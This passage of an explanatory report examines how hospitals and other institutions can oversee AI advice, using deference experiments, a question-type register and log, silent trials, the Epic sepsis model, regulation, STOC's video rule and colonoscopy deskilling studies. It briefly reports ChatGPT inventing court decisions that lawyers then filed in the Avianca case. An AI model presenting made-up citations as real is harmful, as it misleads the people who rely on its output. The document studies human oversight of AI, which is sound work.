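Practice with feedback has the best evidence. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants in one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

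The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, and accuracy among people with AI rose only from 7–11% to 14–17%. The quiz teams learned the answers as they played, and when their two AI partners disagreed, their rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 88%. The questions changed from round to round, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

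The manager can set up similar practice with old cases that he doesn't need for testing the model. A staff member predicts whether a patient came back, sees the model's prediction, makes a final choice and then learns what happened. Suppose the two predictions differ in 20 of 50 cases, and the model's is right in 12 of those 20. The table shows how different people might do on the 20.

| How the person responds | Accepts the model's answer when it is right (of 12) | Keeps their own answer when the model is wrong (of 8) | Right in total (of 20) |
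|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Trusts it too much | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Trusts it too little | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Tells good advice from bad | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The person who trusts the model too much does no better than someone who copies it, and the person who trusts it too little does slightly worse. Their overall scores would be nearly the same, but they need opposite corrections. Twenty disagreements are too few to estimate rates precisely, but enough to identify someone who almost never changes an answer.

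The evidence for recording your own view first is weaker than the usual advice suggests. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, says that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But Xu and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up about as accurate as people who saw it first. Those who saw it first were more likely to defer, especially doctors who also read a written explanation, but that result relies on the flawed measure of deference. Chen's participants always decided first, and the AI's reasoning still influenced them.

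It is still worth having people write down their own answer before seeing the model's, because it takes a minute and creates a record. Without that record, the manager can't tell whether someone trusts the model too much or too little, or treat that person's view as independent of the model's.

Just warning people that the AI lacks some fact isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues gave everyone such a warning, and the AI's reasoning still raised agreement with it. Nobody in the experiment had the extra information without the warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. Before reading the advice, the manager could write down each fact the model lacks and what follows from it, such as "no late pharmacy, so nobody goes home in the evening without their medicines", and then compare the recommendation with each line. The experiment did not test this more demanding version.

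Showing people how accurate the AI has been on each type of question is sensible, but these experiments did not test it directly. The quiz teams provide some indirect evidence that people can use such a record. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked the AIs roughly matched how well the AIs played (a correlation of 0.76 across eight systems), even though the teams had seen no scores in advance. The match was weaker online. The hospital could put a line above each answer, such as "right on 45 of 50 predictions about single patients; never tested on rule changes".

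The manager can also ask the model to point out where to look instead of what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players. In some games the AI revealed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only marked those moments as important. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Revealing the move helped more at the time, but players then made more mistakes on the moves that followed, while those who had received only an alert played the following moves better. An alert alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move, and it gave weaker players less.

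On the ward, the model could mark patients who need a second look at four o'clock and let the experienced nurse decide who stays. A mark alone would probably help new staff less, so they may need to see the model's recommendation as well.

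## Set rules for an institution that uses such advice

The manager now has habits that work for him, but he is sometimes away, and other staff ask the same model about rotas, medicines and complaints. The hospital therefore needs rules that work whoever is asking. Most of what he has learned can be recorded in a register of question types and a log.

### The register

Each row of the register covers one type of question. It gives the model's validated range for that type, the harm a wrong answer could do, and the most deference anyone may give the answer, on the five-step scale from ignoring it to following it outright. The hospital's first four rows might look like this, with invented test results:

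| Type of question | Validated range | Stakes and reversibility | Most deference allowed | Who supplies local facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds that a list of planned discharges will free | Within two beds on 46 of 50 past days | Low; staff can correct a wrong count the same day | Follow unless there is a reason not to | Bed manager |
| Whether a patient over 75 will return within 30 days | Right on 45 of 50 past cases, few of them very frail | High; staff can cancel a home visit but can't undo a bad discharge | Give weight when arranging visits; consult when deciding on discharge | Senior ward nurse |
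| How a new ward rule would affect readmissions | None | High; the hospital can restore the rule but can't undo harm to patients | Consult | Senior ward nurse, after asking pharmacy and transport |
| Doses of medicines to take home | None | High; an overdose can kill | Ignore | Ward pharmacist, who answers instead of the model |

The row on returning patients has two limits because a needless home visit does far less harm than a bad discharge. An untested type of question never gets more than "consult", however well the model does elsewhere. A question that fits no row counts as untested. None of the four rows allows anyone to follow the model outright. The hospital could reserve that for answers checked by ordinary software, such as whether a rota breaks the limit on working hours.

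The real register should name a person and a deputy rather than a job title, because a job can fall vacant without anyone noticing that the facts have stopped arriving. That person checks and dates the local facts in each briefing. If nobody has done so, staff may only consult the answer, even if the row allows more.

### The log

Each log entry records the question, the briefing, the model's version and its advice. It also records what the staff member thought before reading the advice, what they decided, and why they departed from the advice if they did. The entry also includes a date for someone to look up the outcome. Without that date, staff will mostly record outcomes bad enough to produce an incident report.

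Even a complete log can misrepresent the model's accuracy, because staff act on its advice. Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to return, and 30 of them would return without intervention. If the hospital sends a nurse to all 100 and the visits prevent half of those returns, the log will show only 15, and the model will look half as accurate as it was.

### Silent trials

A silent trial avoids this problem. The model receives real cases as they arise, but the staff treating those patients don't see its answers, so the advice can't affect what happens. Someone later compares the answers with the outcomes. A silent trial also has an advantage over a test on old cases, because the model has to work with the notes as they are at the time, before staff fill in the gaps.

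The hospital could run one for three months on every patient over 75 who leaves any ward. The manager should decide in advance what to do if the model predicts something alarming about a patient. One compromise is for a doctor from outside the ward to see only the most urgent warnings and pass on any that look sound. The analysis would then report those patients separately.

A silent trial can't show how staff would use the advice. It also can't replace the small trial of evening discharge, because the ward's patients are still subject to the four o'clock rule.

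### The Epic sepsis model

The history of one sepsis tool gives hospitals good reason to test a tool locally even when it was built for the job. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Outside researchers then tested how well it ranked patients by risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across such tests, so the same product did no better than chance in some places and fairly well in others.

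Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model may have done worse in outsiders' tests than in the company's own partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one.

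Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the company's figures were about right. But all four systems had tuned the model first, so the results don't show how well it works at a hospital that hasn't.

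The details still varied a great deal between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more cases. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, depending on the site.

Live use may also have made the model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions without sending alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care, so only the old version could run in the background.

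### What existing rules require of people

American law treats some medical software as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says, in the condition most relevant here, that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on it when treating a patient. FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version three weeks old, and lists it as final. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions are part of the law.

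To make such a review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it, according to a summary in the National Law Review. A review also takes time, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition. The law firm adds that the FDA has not defined "time-critical" and that the guidance does not address AI specifically.

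These conditions apply to the software and don't oblige a doctor to read anything. The dermatology doctors who used CORA could open its citations, but they still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The conditions also concern health professionals treating individual patients, so they don't fit a finance-trained manager changing a ward rule. The hospital therefore has to specify in its own rules who reads the sources.

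The European Union's AI Act puts more of the duty on people. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, but advice on a ward's discharge rule doesn't clearly fall under it.

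Courts have mostly relied on the much older idea that lawyers are responsible for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. The judge in the Avianca case used that rule to fine the lawyers who had submitted ChatGPT's invented decisions. Some judges have gone further. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. The federal appeals court for the same region considered a similar rule but decided against it in 2024. Requirements differ between courts, so a lawyer has to look up the local ones.

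Rule 11 is the easiest of these for a hospital to copy. Whoever signs a decision vouches for every source and local fact behind it, whether a model or a trainee wrote the draft.

### Explaining the work on video

People can sign things they don't understand, and this has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. AI now proves results in that field that its users may not be able to follow. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the organisers' worry that authors will present papers without being able to answer basic questions about them.

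Every paper for STOC 2027 therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. *Author Video Instructions* says that an author must appear in it and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. A paper with no video by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors must also give their names, disclose their use of AI and submit no more than five papers each.

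The conference tests whether authors can explain their proofs, even though a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, because it also exists so that researchers can learn from one another. An author who can't explain a result is little help with that. A hospital has a different reason to want staff who understand why the AI's advice works, since they are more likely to notice when it stops working. Advice on evening discharge, for example, may be right only while a late pharmacy is open.

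Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, accepts in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that the video will check whether at least one author understands the paper. He worries that it will also hurt people whose first language isn't English. An author could read out an AI-written script, though he thinks that would be easy to spot. The organisers call the rules experiments, and authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the videos work. Despite the limit of five papers, the public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been even more without the limit.

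Before anyone acts on advice in a high-stakes row, the hospital can have the person responsible explain to a colleague, without looking at the model's text, what the advice depends on and what would make it wrong. This takes less effort and also lets the colleague ask questions.

### What happens to specialists' skill

All these rules assume that the hospital still employs people who can recognise a bad answer. A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), raised the worry that AI might erode that ability. It looked at doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done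 without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the doctors began using the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

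But the study did not randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than Osmani's figures suggest, but the new patients may have differed from the old ones in ways that the adjustment missed.

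Another result in the study supports that suspicion. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% from before they had it. Earlier trials had found that such tools raise detection by about eight points. Something, such as a change in patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

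A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
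|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the tool was statistically significant. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest lasting effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegian ones had lost it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. That is only mildly reassuring for a hospital that intends to keep its AI. Switching the AI off on certain days is a good way to measure whether staff are losing skill, but nobody has shown that it prevents the loss. The Polish doctors had such days, and their detection rate fell anyway.

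### The cost of having nobody who would notice

Experienced staff are expensive, and a better model makes them look less necessary. Suppose that, after a successful trial, the model helps select 1,000 patients a year for evening discharge, and 2% of its choices are dangerous. A nurse who reviews them all and spots 60% of the dangerous ones stops 12 a year. If her time costs $30,000 a year, each one she stops costs $2,500. A new model then cuts the dangerous share to 0.2%. She now stops an average of 1.2 a year, at $25,000 each, and someone proposes ending her reviews to save money.

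Her reviews may still be worthwhile if they prevent a death, and they also show how the model is performing. If an update or a change in patients raised the share of dangerous choices back to 2%, she would start finding one about once a month. Without her, the hospital would depend on incident reports, which no one would write until patients had been harmed.

Reviewing one discharge in five costs $6,000, but at the 2% rate she would find a dangerous choice only about once every five months, and the other discharges would go ahead unchecked. The hospital could review every case for the first few months after any change and a sample the rest of the time. The reviews also keep her in practice if she learns the outcomes, though nobody knows how much practice she needs.

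The hospital will also have to replace her one day, and new staff who have only ever confirmed a model's choices may never learn to make their own. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. This is some evidence against the fear, but the study covered only six doctors, and a trainee can learn more from a spot marked on a screen than from a yes-or-no answer on whether a patient can go home.

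### When to revise the rules

Each row of the register should list the model's exact version and an expiry date. When the company releases a new version, the row drops to "consult" until that version has passed a test on cases the hospital kept back. This applies even when the new version is better, because the settings may no longer fit it. Staying with an old version is also risky. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues, years after outsiders had found it weak.

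A change in the field should have the same effect, such as a new guideline, a different mix of patients like the one in Poland, or a new bus timetable. The person who supplies the local facts is the most likely to hear of such changes, so they should be able to lower a row's limit at once without asking a committee. Raising it again should require a new test.

The slowest changes show up only in the log. Suppose the model was right 90% of the time when the hospital tested it, and someone checks the outcomes in batches of 50. If its accuracy hasn't changed, about one batch in 40 will have 40 or fewer right answers by chance. With four batches a year, a rule that suspends the row at 40 or fewer would raise a false alarm about once a decade. If accuracy had fallen to 80%, the rule would catch the drop in the first batch a little more than half the time, and within two batches about 80% of the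 time. For predictions that staff act on, the hospital should also repeat a short silent trial each year, because a home visit that prevents the predicted outcome looks the same in the log as a wrong prediction.
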